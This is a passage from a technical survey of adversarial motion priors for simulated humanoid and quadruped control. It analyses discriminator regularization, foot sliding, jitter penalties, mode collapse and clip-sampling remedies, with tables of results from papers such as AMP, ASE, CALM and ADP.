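| Entropy bonus | Rewards uncertain predictions | Weak unless the discriminator learns very slowly |

The researchers were surprised that dropout and weight decay worked so well, since they had not seen either used in earlier work on adversarial imitation. Both needed unusually strong settings. Dropout worked best when it switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was much stronger than is usual in supervised learning.

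A low learning rate partly replaced a regularizer. Without any regularization, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. AMP instead gives its discriminator a step size 2.5 to 5 times larger than the policy's. The two systems use different optimizers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, AMP might have performed better without its gradient penalty if its discriminator had learned more slowly, and the published ablation doesn't show whether it would have.

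Orsini and colleagues found that regularization made little or no difference on the four easiest locomotion tasks but helped on the humanoid and hand tasks, where several methods worked about equally well. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) had concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation, which reuses old experience to train the policy, needs a gradient penalty. But Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any regularizer on all four locomotion tasks that the two studies share. They point out that the earlier study used a single configuration of the other settings.

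Regularization helped more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better on human data. The researchers suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to the quirks of human behaviour. This is relevant to motion priors, which are usually trained on clips of people or animals, but the evidence comes from only two tasks with a robot hand.

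Some of the agents may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the quality of the discriminator. In five tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell or dropped the pen. GAIL's logarithmic reward is always positive, so every extra step adds to the return, and a walker can learn to stay upright even with a poor discriminator. This reward did much better on these tasks than one that is always negative, until the researchers removed the advantage of longer episodes. They concluded that the incentive to prolong episodes had driven much of the learning.

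The study is compatible with AMP's ablation, which compares a gradient penalty only with no penalty. Orsini and colleagues show that other ways of restraining the discriminator can work as well or slightly better. Their agents also used a cross-entropy loss (or, with PUGAIL, a variant of it), which suggests that a least-squares loss isn't essential once the discriminator is well regularized. But they measured only the task return, and a humanoid can earn a high return while its arms jitter, which is the kind of fault a motion prior should prevent. These results therefore don't show whether dropout or weight decay would produce motion as natural as a gradient penalty does.

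### Steadying the discriminator with joint tracking

Another remedy is to keep the discriminator unchanged and add a steadier reward. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained a single policy to make a four-legged robot run, turn, jump and do backflips, using a separate discriminator for each reference motion. The style reward helped the robot find a credible gait early in training, but it gave too little detail later, which led to mode collapse and unstable training.

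They therefore added a tracking reward for joint angles and foot positions. This reward has the opposite weakness, because it is close to zero when the robot's pose is far from the reference. A schedule multiplies the tracking term by 1 minus the average style reward, so the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as the average rises from 0.2 to 0.7. This is meant to give detailed guidance when the discriminator's scores are low.

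The table compares versions in simulation. All versions of the paper's own method also include a reward for following the root's path, except in a separate test that removed it. Episodes end when the root strays too far from the reference, so longer episodes mean the robot followed the clip for longer.

| Version | Joint-angle error (rad²) | Episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.08 | 167 |
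| Without the schedule | 0.10 | 179 |
| Without any style or joint-tracking reward | 5.14 | 110 |
| Earlier tracking method | 0.25 | 143 |
| GAIL | 0.17 | 55 |
| WASABI | 4.14 | 23 |

The full method followed the joints more closely than GAIL, and its episodes lasted about three times as long. The schedule made little difference. The version without it had slightly longer episodes and a slightly higher return, but episode lengths had a spread of about 120 steps for both versions, so neither is clearly better. The WASABI result is weak evidence about its Wasserstein loss, because that method learns from the path of the robot's root and has no joint angles to imitate.

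None of the ablations removes joint tracking alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on stability. A fixed formula plausibly steadies training because its reward for a given pose never changes. But joint tracking again ties the policy to the timing of a clip, which Yang and colleagues accept to get several precise skills from one policy.

### Smoothness and missing features

All the regularizers above control how the discriminator uses the features it receives. AMP computes its gradient penalty with respect to those features, so the penalty has no effect on anything they leave out, such as contact forces.

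*ADP* changes the discriminator's input features instead. Its discriminator receives measures of the body's dynamics, such as centre-of-mass motion, momentum and contact forces, which ordinary motion priors don't regulate directly. In simulated walking with pushes, the humanoid withstood impulses 16.7 per cent larger than with AMP before its success rate fell below 80 per cent. It also recovered in about half the time, and its error in following the commanded velocity was 35.4 per cent lower. *ADP* also replaced the recorded reference motion with trajectories computed by an optimizer, so the new features may account for only part of the improvement.

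## Foot sliding and other faults the discriminator cannot see

A character trained with AMP can walk in a recognizable style while its feet slide over the ground. The style reward may do little to stop this, because the discriminator receives only a short list of motion features, not the full state of the simulation. A fault that hardly changes those features has little effect on the reward.

### The observation map

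Peng and colleagues call the function that extracts these features the observation map. For each of two consecutive states, it gives the discriminator:

- the linear and angular velocity of the root
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the root

The list contains no contact forces, joint torques or height above the ground. It also omits whatever happens between the two states. The simulator takes 1,200 steps a second and the policy acts 30 times a second, so the two states are 40 simulation steps apart, and a foot could hit the ground hard and rebound between them.

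The discriminator also has no information about the order of events more than a thirtieth of a second apart. If a clip shows a hop, a turn and another hop, a character that does both hops before the turn gets nearly the same style reward. But it would lose reward for hopping far more often than the clip does, because the ideal score depends on how common each transition is.

When two motions share all these features, they get the same style reward, so which one the policy learns depends on the task reward, or on chance if the task reward is also the same. For example, a character standing on both feet can push its legs outward against the friction of the floor. The forces from the two legs cancel and nothing moves, so the features match those of a relaxed stance, although the joints exert much more torque. On a robot this would waste power and heat the motors.

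Recent systems often give the discriminator a longer list of the same kind of inputs. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives its discriminator 80 numbers per state, which include the root's height and the direction of gravity but no contacts, forces or torques.

### A sliding foot in numbers

Foot sliding differs from the outward push because AMP's features do contain the evidence. When the character isn't turning,

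foot's speed over the ground = root's speed + foot's speed relative to the root

Suppose the root moves forward at 1.2 m/s. It covers 40 mm between two states, so a planted foot has to move 40 mm backward relative to the root. If the foot moves back only 35 mm, it slides forward by 5 mm, or at 0.15 m/s. Over 0.6 seconds of ground contact, the slide adds up to 9 cm, enough for a viewer to notice.

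Each of these numbers looks normal on its own. A backward movement of 35 mm is right for someone walking at 1.05 m/s, but it doesn't match a root speed of 1.2 m/s. The discriminator has to learn how foot movement relates to root speed. It also has to infer from the pose which foot is carrying weight, because a foot in mid-swing should move over the ground.

By a rough estimate, foot sliding may reduce the reward very little. AMP's gradient penalty keeps the typical slope of the discriminator's score near the clips below about 0.6. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the slide shifts the features by 0.1 in total (an invented but plausible figure), the score drops by at most about 0.06. Around a score of 0, the style reward changes half as fast as the score, so it drops by at most about 0.03. After weighting, that is 0.015 per step with AMP's weight of 0.5, or 0.003 with the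 passive-walking study's weight of 0.1.

If sliding raises the task reward by more than that, for instance by keeping the trunk's speed steadier, the policy is exploiting the combined reward. If it doesn't, a gait without sliding has the higher return, but the difference is small and noisy, so training may take a long time to remove the slide. Retraining the discriminator should help somewhat, because as the rest of the gait improves, sliding becomes one of the few remaining differences from the clips.

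### Velocities that the poses already imply

AMP's ablation shows that a feature can matter even when the others imply it. Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features and left the discriminator with two consecutive poses. In principle, the difference between the poses gives the joint velocities. That was enough for some motions, but for rolling, the character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead.

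This is probably because poses change so little between two states. A joint that turns at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radians in that time, while its angle may vary by a radian or more over the whole clip. To distinguish a rolling character from a still one by poses alone, the discriminator's output has to change sharply over differences of about 0.1 radians, which the gradient penalty discourages. With a velocity feature, the same joint has a value of 3 when the character is rolling and 0 when it is still.

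The frozen pose also didn't risk ending the episode early. In most tasks, an episode ended when any part of the body except the feet touched the ground, but the researchers disabled this rule for rolling. They don't report the style reward for the frozen pose or for a proper roll, so it is unclear whether the pose was an exploit or a local optimum.

A similar effect occurs when the policy's own input lacks velocities. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained a humanoid to follow thousands of clips and then removed the reference joint velocities from the policy's input. The policy could still have worked out the velocities from the reference joint angles and a history of the previous ten steps, which it continued to receive. But on 1,024 test motions, its joint-velocity error rose by 15 per cent and its joint-angle error by 8 per cent.

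### Jitter and energy penalties

Jitter is a rapid, small shaking of the joints. A policy that acts 30 times a second can reverse a joint's target at every step, which shakes the joint 15 times a second. A single transition contains at most one reversal, and natural motion also contains reversals, such as at the end of each leg swing. The discriminator can lower its score for reversals that are much more frequent than in the clips, but it needs at least three states to distinguish a shake from a single reversal. A small shake also changes the features very little.

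An energy penalty acts on jitter directly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Perpetual Humanoid Control for Real-time Simulated Avatars*, trained a policy to imitate more than 11,000 clips with a tracking reward, an AMP style reward and this extra term:

energy reward = −0.0005 × sum over joints of (torque × angular velocity)²

The penalty on squared joint power is meant to prevent high-frequency jitter of the feet, which can appear when a humanoid has to balance without external help. Mechanical power is torque times angular velocity, and squaring it penalizes short bursts more than steady work at the same average power. A joint that works steadily at 10 watts loses 0.05 reward per step, while one that alternates between 0 and 20 watts loses an average of 0.1.

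Luo and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier one, UHC, which normally relies on an artificial force on the pelvis to stay upright. They measured how far each character's accelerations differed from those in the clips, an error that jitter increases. On the training clips, this error was 3.3 mm per frame² for the new controller, 4.4 for UHC with the force and 10.9 for UHC without it. They report that UHC without the force "uses high-frequency jitter to stay balanced".

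They credit the energy penalty and the motion prior together for the low error, and no ablation separates their effects. The controllers also differ in other ways, including how they represent actions. Luo and colleagues did not report foot sliding because all the compared methods use a physics simulation. Simulated friction resists sliding, but a foot still slips whenever the horizontal force on it exceeds what friction can supply.

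Smoothness penalties can make it harder for a policy to follow fast motions. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid policy trained without any smoothing completed more of the motions than a baseline with smoothness penalties in its reward, but it jittered throughout. The proportion of high-frequency variation in its actions was 0.063, compared with 0.009 for the baseline. Two auxiliary training losses that encourage smooth actions, CAPS and Grad-CAPS, reduced the jitter nearly to the baseline's level without smoothness penalties in the reward.

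### Sliding that is already in the clips

Foot sliding sometimes comes from the reference clip, because retargeting a person's motion to a robot can make the feet slide. A discriminator trained on such clips learns sliding as part of the style and scores a policy with steady feet as less like the data. A tracking reward also favors sliding, since the foot's target position moves while the foot should be standing still.

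The retargeting method in Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, shows how this can happen. It scales a person's movements to a robot's proportions with separate factors for the root's path and for each body part:

target foot position = k × s_foot × (foot position − root position) + k × s_root × root position

Here k adjusts for the person's height. If the person's foot stands still, the foot position is constant, and the target moves at

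target foot speed = k × (s_root − s_foot) × root speed

With k = 1, s_root = 0.8, s_foot = 0.7 and a root speed of 1.2 m/s, the target slides forward at 0.12 m/s, nearly as fast as the foot in the earlier example. The target stands still only if the two factors are equal. A later step fits the robot's joints to these targets and may change the result somewhat. Araújo and colleagues found that scaling the root's path uniformly was crucial to avoid introducing foot sliding.

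"Retargeting Matters" tested how retargeting affects tracking by training a separate policy on each of four retargeted versions of 21 motions. The versions came from the paper's own method, GMR; the robot's manufacturer, Unitree; and two open-source retargeters, ProtoMotions and the one distributed with Perpetual Humanoid Control (PHC). For 14 of the motions, all four versions gave success rates above 98 per cent. For four of the other seven, the table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which the policy completed the clip in a second simulator.

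| Motion | PHC | GMR | ProtoMotions | Unitree | Fault in the weakest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
| Dance 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
| Dance 5 | 100 | 51 | 100 | 100 | Waist angle jumps suddenly |
| Run, stop and go | 74 | 100 | 26 | 100 | Legs pass through each other |

The researchers didn't link sliding to failure. A policy succeeded if it reached the end of the clip with its body's height and orientation close to the reference, which a robot can do with sliding feet. The study measures success and tracking error but not foot speed, so it doesn't show how much sliding the policies copied. Sliding in the data may therefore go unnoticed because a policy can reproduce it without failing.

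Designers can check for this by measuring the clips before training. *ReActor* (2026) defines foot sliding as the average speed of the robot's feet while the reference motion has them on the ground. Its method retargets motion with a policy in a physics simulator, and it did better than GMR and another method on every measure, on two humanoids. Some sliding remained because the method doesn't force the robot's contacts to match the reference. The foot-sliding measure also counts a foot that lifts off too early, so it combines slipping with timing errors.

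If the trained policy's feet slide but the feet in the clips don't, the fault is in the reward or the training. If the feet in the clips also slide, a penalty on sliding would conflict with the style reward, so it is better to correct the clips.

### Slip penalties and contact labels

A simple slip penalty multiplies a weight by the squared horizontal speed of each foot that touches the ground. With a weight of 1, the penalty for the 0.15 m/s slide is 0.0225 per step, compared with the estimated 0.015 from the style reward. The simulator provides exact contacts and speeds, so the penalty doesn't depend on what the discriminator has learned. However, a policy can also reduce the penalty by keeping its feet on the ground for less time. *TAGA* (2026), which trains humanoids on difficult terrain, combines an AMP reward with penalties for foot sliding, stumbling and loss of ground contact.

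*Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) uses AMP's style reward to enforce a kinematic pattern and adds a separate reward for softening impacts. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained every policy in their study with penalties on foot slip, contact forces and rapid changes of action, so the study can't show how much those penalties helped.

Too many such terms can stop a robot from doing its task. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) tested AMP with added hand-written style rewards for leg swing, ground contact and foot clearance. With trotting as the reference motion, the robot almost never got over hurdles. The researchers explain that the discriminator favoured motion close to trotting on flat ground, and the extra terms restricted the legs further. The terms came from the researchers' own method, so a version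 tuned for AMP might have done better.

Designers can also give the discriminator a label for whether each foot is on the ground. Kinematic animation, which generates poses without simulating forces, has used such labels. *GANimator* (2022), which generates new animation from a single clip, adds contact labels to its motion features to reduce foot sliding. According to *StepControl* (2026), other systems penalize foot speed whenever their network predicts contact.

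Motion capture usually has no contact sensors, so researchers have to estimate the foot-contact labels. *UnderPressure* (2022) finds that thresholds on a foot's position and speed get about 90 per cent of these labels right, but work poorly on disturbed motion. A speed threshold can also hide foot sliding, because if a foot counts as planted only when it is nearly still, a sliding foot is labelled as being in the air.

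### A discriminator for forces and momentum

The discriminator in *ADP*, which judges dynamics features such as momentum and contact forces, also receives a contact label for each foot but no joint features. The optimizer behind its reference data treats the robot as a single rigid body and searches for foot forces that satisfy

mass × acceleration = weight + sum of the foot forces

while keeping the horizontal force on each foot within the limit that friction can supply. In principle, this helps against sliding. In a simulator with ordinary friction, a slipping foot pushes horizontally with exactly the maximum that friction allows, so the ratio of horizontal to vertical force gives the discriminator a more direct sign of slipping than a difference of 5 mm in position.

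The experiments tested balance instead, by giving a simulated humanoid a sudden push of 3 m/s from four directions and counting how often it stayed upright.

| Version | Stayed upright (%) |
|---|---|
| ADP with a window of 8 steps | 91.4 |
| Without contact forces | 82.0 |
| Without angular momentum | 45.3 |
| Without contact labels | 30.5 |
| Window of 1 step | 28.1 |
| Window of 4 steps | 49.2 |
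| Window of 16 steps | 33.6 |
| Same features, fixed formula instead of a discriminator | 14.1 |
| AMP | 73.4 |

AMP and ADP took their reference data from the same optimized trajectories, so the data doesn't explain why ADP did better. The features alone don't explain it either, since ADP with a single step did much worse than AMP. ADP's discriminator also received the commanded velocity and the robot's current error in following it, which may partly explain ADP's lower velocity error.

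The contact labels resemble the velocity features in AMP's ablation. A nonzero force on a foot already implies contact, yet removing the labels hurt far more than removing the forces. But the researchers kept the reward weights fixed when they removed features, which probably favours the version with all the features.

The experiments didn't measure foot sliding, so they don't show whether ADP reduces it. ADP also lacks the joint information that AMP uses, so two motions with the same momentum and foot forces get the same score even if one has an unnatural arm posture. The ADP paper acknowledges that the method doesn't enforce natural joint motion and proposes combining it with kinematic features.

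### Why more features can make training worse

A one-step window can't show a foot changing from swing to stance. Other projects also give the discriminator several states, with ten steps in Perpetual Humanoid Control and short sequences in *TTT-Parkour* (2026) and *Booster Lab* (2026). But with a 16-step window, ADP's success rate dropped to about a third. The ADP paper attributes this to the larger input and to timing differences between the optimizer's simplified robot and the full simulated one.

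Small differences also add up across features. Suppose the policy differs from the clips by half a standard deviation on each feature, and the features are independent and normally distributed. An ideal discriminator would classify 60 per cent of samples correctly with one feature, 84 per cent with 16 and 98 per cent with 64. Accuracy would rise more slowly in practice because real motion features are far from independent. But a window of several states contains many more features. In the passive-walking study, the 80 numbers per state would become 640 in a window of eight states. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the discriminator saturates.

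Extra discriminator features do the most harm when they reveal a difference the policy can't remove. Luo and colleagues point out that a real foot has several moving segments, so a simulated foot can't reproduce its motion exactly. More detailed foot features might expose sliding, but they would also let the discriminator recognize the simulated foot in every frame. Contact labels carry a similar risk if they come from a speed threshold for the clips but from the simulator's contact forces for the policy. Using the same rule for both avoids that mismatch, and a separate slip penalty discourages sliding without using the discriminator.

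## Policies that imitate only a few of the reference clips

A policy can also fail by imitating only some of the behaviours in its dataset. If the dataset contains walking, kicking and rolling but the character only ever walks, each of its transitions may match the data, so extra features would not help the discriminator detect the problem. This is called mode collapse, a term taken from image GANs that learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in AMP that, with a large and varied dataset, the policy tends to imitate a small subset of the behaviours and may ignore others that would have served its task better. They don't quantify the effect.

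### What a repeated clip earns

Suppose a dataset has ten clips of equal length with no transitions in common, and the policy performs clip 1 perfectly, over and over. A discriminator that has so far trained only against clumsy motion would give every step nearly the maximum reward. Retraining changes this. Each clip supplies a tenth of the clip samples, but clip 1 now supplies all the policy samples, so AMP's style reward for clip 1 under an ideal discriminator is

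1 − [1/(0.1 + 1)]² = 0.17

The table extends the calculation to other policies.

| What the policy did before retraining | Reward for clip 1 | Reward for clip 2 | Reward for clips 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 only | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clip 2 only | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Clips 1 and 2 equally | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| All ten equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ideal discriminator favours neglected clips only after the policy has neglected them. In the last row, the policy earns 0.75 per step whichever clip it performs, so if it drifts into repeating clip 1, its reward stays the same until the discriminator retrains. The one-clip policy therefore exploits a discriminator saved before retraining, because it earns as much as a policy that performs every clip.

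Retraining then lowers the reward for repeating the clip, but this may not restore coverage. In the first row, a policy that switches to repeating clip 2 gets the same reward, 1 per step, as one that divides its time among all nine neglected clips, so PPO doesn't favor the varied policy. If the policy settles on clip 2, the next retraining raises the reward for clip 1 again, and the policy could alternate between the two indefinitely. The replay buffer dampens these swings, but it covers only about 24 rounds of training, and learning a new clip probably takes much longer.

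The policy may also keep imitating only clip 1. To learn clip 2, it has to go through failed attempts, which get no reward from an ideal discriminator, while imitating clip 1 still gets 0.17. The policy is then at a local optimum, which is harder to leave if imitating clip 1 also satisfies the task reward.

### Codes that a second network must recognize

One family of remedies gives the policy an extra input, a code z that stands for a skill, and rewards it for moving differently under different codes. *ASE* (2022), short for Adversarial Skill Embeddings, draws z at random from the surface of a sphere. An additional network, the encoder, receives a transition and estimates which code produced it. The reward at each step is

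reward = −log(1 − D) + β × log q(z | transition)

Here D is the discriminator's output, q(z | transition) is how likely the encoder considers the true code, and β is a weight. The second term approximates the mutual information between codes and motion:

mutual information = H(z) − H(z | transition)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The designer fixes the distribution of z, so H(z) is constant, and the policy can increase the mutual information only by making the code easier to infer from the motion. If a policy performs clip 1 under every code, the encoder can't infer the code from the motion, so the policy receives little reward from this term.

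The policy could still choose a behaviour based on the first code of an episode and ignore any later code. ASE therefore changes the code during episodes. It also adds a diversity term to the policy's loss, which penalizes a mismatch between the distance separating two codes and the difference in action probabilities under them.

ASE trained a character on 187 clips, about 30 minutes of everyday movement and swordplay. The trained policy then generated 1,000 trajectories from random codes, and each was assigned to the clip that most often contained the closest match to its transitions. Without the mutual-information reward and the diversity term, a large portion of the trajectories matched a single clip of a person standing idle, while with both, the matches were spread more evenly over the dataset.

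*ASE* also describes a test that switched codes midway through about 1,000 trajectories and recorded which clips the character moved between. The paper reports transitions between about 10 per cent of all possible pairs of clips. But 1,000 trajectories with one switch each can include at most 1,000 different pairs, or 3 per cent of the nearly 35,000 possible with 187 clips. The 10 per cent figure therefore presumably refers to the 50 most frequently matched clips, which the paper plots. If so, it leaves out most of the clips that the policy neglected.

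To test whether variety is useful, the researchers trained a separate high-level policy for each task. Each policy chooses a new code six times a second. The table gives the average return on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Neither term | Diversity term only | Mutual information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Knock over an object | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
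| Move to a location | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Move at a target speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The mutual-information reward accounts for most of the gain. With that reward in place, the diversity term hardly affected the returns, but it increased the number of clip pairs the character could move between.

The weakness of this reward is that a trivial difference in motion may be enough for the encoder to tell codes apart. A character could stand idle and hold its sword at a slightly different angle for each code. The encoder receives the position of the sword's tip, so it could learn to infer the code from the angle, and the discriminator might accept all the angles as close enough to the idle clip. The policy would then collect most of both rewards by imitating one clip. There is some evidence that ASE fails to reproduce some of the harder clips. *PADL* (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues,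 2022) describes an early experiment that annotated the motions of a trained ASE policy with text. Often, no code produced the more complicated skills in the dataset.

Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, use a fixed number of separate skills instead of a continuous sphere. Their method, CASSI, keeps AMP's discriminator and adds a classifier that tries to name the skill from a short stretch of motion. With N equally likely skills, the skill reward is

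skill reward = log q(skill | motion) + log N

A classifier that ignores the motion gives a reward of 0, and a perfect one gives log N for N skills, or 1.79 for six. The tests used a four-legged robot and six kinds of motion, including trotting, leaping and crawling. The data was cut into unlabelled pieces eight steps long, so the policy had to discover the skills itself.

The features the designer gives the classifier determine what counts as a different skill. If these features describe only the movement of the robot's trunk, six speeds of trotting could earn the full 1.79. Adding joint angles lets the classifier recognize gaits, but the policy can still distinguish its skills by speed. The skill reward doesn't depend on the clips, so six recognizable skills need not match the six in the data.

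CASSI also addresses a local optimum that affects skill rewards. Early in training the policy moves similarly under every code, so the classifier learns nothing and its reward doesn't help the policy diversify. Li, Blaes and colleagues train several classifiers and add a bonus where they disagree, which encourages the policy to try unfamiliar motions. The bonus improves exploration, but it doesn't reduce the reward for trivial differences.

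### Discriminators that know which clip to expect

A more direct remedy is to condition the discriminator on the clip the policy should be performing. Juravsky and colleagues compute a code for each clip from its motion and a written caption. During training, they give the code of a randomly chosen clip to both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator learns to accept only transitions from that clip. Its negative examples include the policy's transitions and recorded transitions from other clips, so it learns to reject even perfect walking when the code is for a kick.

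In the example with ten clips, a policy that always performs clip 1 would now match only one code in ten. An ideal discriminator would give it no reward for the other nine, so its average reward would be a tenth of that of a policy that performs every clip on request. Repeating one clip is no longer an exploit, even before retraining, but it can still be a local optimum if the other clips are hard to learn.

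In an appendix to *PADL*, Juravsky and colleagues say that their method reduces mode collapse compared with AMP and ASE because it assigns each of its 131 clips a code in advance. AMP's discriminator doesn't check for a particular clip, so the policy can complete its task with only a few skills. ASE draws codes at random, so nothing guarantees that any code corresponds to a particular clip. The appendix doesn't compare the coverage of the three methods, and the paper's coverage test only compares ways of computing the codes within PADL. Assigning every clip a code also doesn't guarantee that the policy learns to perform each clip well.

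*CALM* (2023), or Conditional Adversarial Latent Models, doesn't need captions. It turns two-second excerpts into codes with an encoder that it trains together with the policy. This joint training creates another possible exploit. If the encoder gave a walk and a kick nearly the same code, the discriminator would have to accept both under that code, and the policy could always walk when given it. CALM includes a loss that pushes the codes of different excerpts apart, which should discourage this.

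Both methods still score one transition at a time, so a policy can skip part of a clip. Suppose a two-second excerpt of a sword stroke begins with half a second of standing ready, and the character stands ready for the whole two seconds. All its transitions occur in the excerpt, but it makes them four times as often as the excerpt does. If we leave out the extra negative examples, an ideal discriminator outputs D = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The logarithmic reward that CALM uses is then 0.22 per step, against 0.69 for the full stroke. Standing still earns about a third of the intended reward with little risk of falling, so it could well be a local optimum.

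Broader labels work in a similar way. The survey by Li and colleagues describes several systems, such as Multi-AMP and CASE, that condition the discriminator and the policy on a class of motion. Collapse can then happen only within a class. If the class "kick" contains eight kicks, the policy may learn just one. *Humanoid Dodgeball* uses four discriminators, one for each direction, which likewise limits collapse to the clips for a single direction.

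### Discrete codes and competing measures of coverage

*Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) trains a policy to track all the clips without adversarial training, using a reward formula like DeepMimic's. At each step, an encoder looks at the current state and the next two reference frames and selects one of 512 codes. A decoder then turns the state and the code into an action, with the code as its only information about the clip. After this training, another network, the prior, learns which codes are likely in each state, so that the character can move without a reference clip.

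A faithful prior reproduces the imbalance of the dataset and rarely selects the codes for rare motions. The researchers therefore retrain it with a reward for novelty:

novelty reward = √(constant / number of recent matches to the same clip frame)

The character earns a tenth as much reward for a frame it has matched 100 times as for one it has matched once, and it earns nothing for a state that matches no frame. With this reward, the character visited the dataset's frames almost equally often. Because the reward is based on single frames, the character could in principle collect it by passing through rare poses without completing the movements they belong to.

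Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with the published ASE and CALM models. They generated about a million frames from random codes with each method, then searched these for the best match to every frame in the clips. The table combines their result with two measurements from *CALM*.

| Measure | ASE | CALM | Neural Categorical Priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip frames with a match scoring above 0.5 | 77.1% | 69.6% | 94.6% |
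| Inception score for motions from random codes | 18.6 | 19.8 | not tested |
| Motions that raters judged similar to the requested clip | 35% | 78% | not tested |

The measures rank ASE and CALM differently. The inception score depends on how confidently a classifier can assign the generated motions to clips and how evenly the motions spread over those clips. Its maximum is the number of clips the classifier can assign. CALM was trained on 160 clips, so the two scores, both near 20, suggest limited variety, although clips that look alike also lower the score. On frame matches, CALM ranks below ASE at the threshold of 0.5. But Zhu and colleagues consider CALM more diverse based on the full distribution of match scores, so the ranking depends partly on the threshold.

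The 94.6 per cent figure probably makes the paper's own method look better than it is. The match score averages a joint term and a root-velocity term, and both also appear in the reward used to train that method's policy. ASE and CALM were trained on a discriminator's output instead. A clip frame also counts as covered if just one frame in a million matches it well. The measure therefore shows which poses the character can reach, but not how often it reaches them or whether it performs them in the right order.

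The raters instead judged whether the character performed the requested clip. CALM more than doubled ASE's result on this measure but barely changed the inception score. Conditioning the discriminator on the clip therefore seems to have improved control much more than variety.

### Hard clips in tracking policies

A tracking reward compares the character with a specified clip, so the policy can't substitute an easier one. But a single policy trained on many clips maximizes its average return over all of them, so it can neglect the hard ones. Common clips such as walking influence that average most. According to Zhu and colleagues, agile movements such as combinations of punches are at a disadvantage both because they are rarer in recordings and because they are physically harder to imitate.

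Falling early in hard clips can also reduce how much the policy practises them. Suppose a tenth of all episodes use hard clips and end after 10 steps because the character falls, while the rest use easy clips and last 100 steps. The hard clips then supply only about 1 per cent of the training steps.

If one network could track every clip well, a policy that neglected the hard ones would have a lower average return than it could achieve, so it would be at a local optimum. If the network is too small, however, improving slightly on 90 easy clips may raise the average return more than learning one hard clip. Neglecting the hard clip then gives a higher average return, and longer training won't help.

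A common remedy is to train more often on clips that the policy tracks badly. Zhu and colleagues choose clip i with

probability of clip i ∝ (1 − Rᵢ)^α

where Rᵢ is the policy's reward on the clip, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the choice favours failures. With α = 2, a clip with a reward of 0.4 comes up 36 times as often as one with a reward of 0.9.

This rule can waste training on clips that the body can't perform. Suppose 100 clips each have a reward of 0.9 and one infeasible clip always has a reward of 0. With α = 2, the infeasible clip has a weight of 1, and the other 100 have a combined weight of 1. Half of all episodes would then use the infeasible clip.

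Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used two safeguards when training their humanoid tracker. They removed unsuitable clips before training, leaving 11,151 for training and 1,024 for testing. They also mixed the failure-weighted choice of clips with a uniform one, so that the policy kept practising clips it had already learned. Their method also weights phases within a clip. If a long dance contains one difficult jump, more episodes can begin near the jump, which requires starting the robot from a state partway through the clip.

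The ablations test six other design choices, such as the policy's history of past states and the stiffness of the joints, but all the variants use the same reward and method of choosing clips. They therefore don't measure how much failure-weighted sampling contributes. The comparison with ASE and CALM doesn't isolate that contribution either, because the methods differ in almost every other respect.

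The results show how a policy could neglect some clips and still have a perfect success rate. Every variant completed all 1,024 test motions, but a motion counted as complete if the robot's torso never touched the ground, so a robot that stood still during a kick would also have passed. The tracking errors are more informative. The standard policy's joint-angle error averaged 0.377 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.093 across motions. This fairly even spread suggests that the policy abandoned few motions outright.

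The error in the robot's position varied much more, with a mean of 0.197 m and a standard deviation of 0.233 m, so a minority of motions had far larger errors than the rest. These larger errors may come from drift rather than neglect of those clips, because the policy receives the reference's velocity but not its location, and small errors can add up over a long motion.

Another remedy is to train a separate network on the hard clips. Li and colleagues list Perpetual Humanoid Control among the systems that train networks progressively in this way. The designers first train one network on the whole dataset. When it stops improving, they freeze it and train another on the clips it still fails, then train a further network to combine them. Freezing preserves the easy skills while the new network learns the hard ones, and the added capacity helps if the first network was too small. Infeasible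 clips are still a problem because they remain among the failures at every stage.

### When the task needs only some clips

When a policy also has a task, it often should neglect some clips. Peng and colleagues used 15 clips of walking or punching to train a character to walk up to a target and punch it, and the character should not punch while the target is out of reach. They also added clips of getting up from the ground to another dataset, which the character needed only after a fall. The discriminator in the ten-clip example would keep raising the reward for such clips until the policy used them as often as they appear in the data, even where they are useless.

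Missing clips hurt performance when the task requires the motions they contain. On a task with varying target speeds, AMP reached a return of 0.90 with a full set of walking, jogging and running clips, but only 0.46 with walking clips alone and 0.63 with running clips alone. A policy that was trained on the full set but imitated only the walking clips would probably do about as badly as the one trained on walking clips alone.

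Zhu and colleagues trained a high-level policy to strike a pillar, with and without a penalty for departing from the balanced prior. The policy trained without the penalty earned slightly more task reward, but the penalized one used much more varied movements. The unpenalized policy might be good enough for a robot, but a game designer may want a character that varies its strikes. The designer has to add that preference to the reward, because the task reward is the same whether the strikes vary or repeat.

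## Why tracking rewards let a policy neglect some joints

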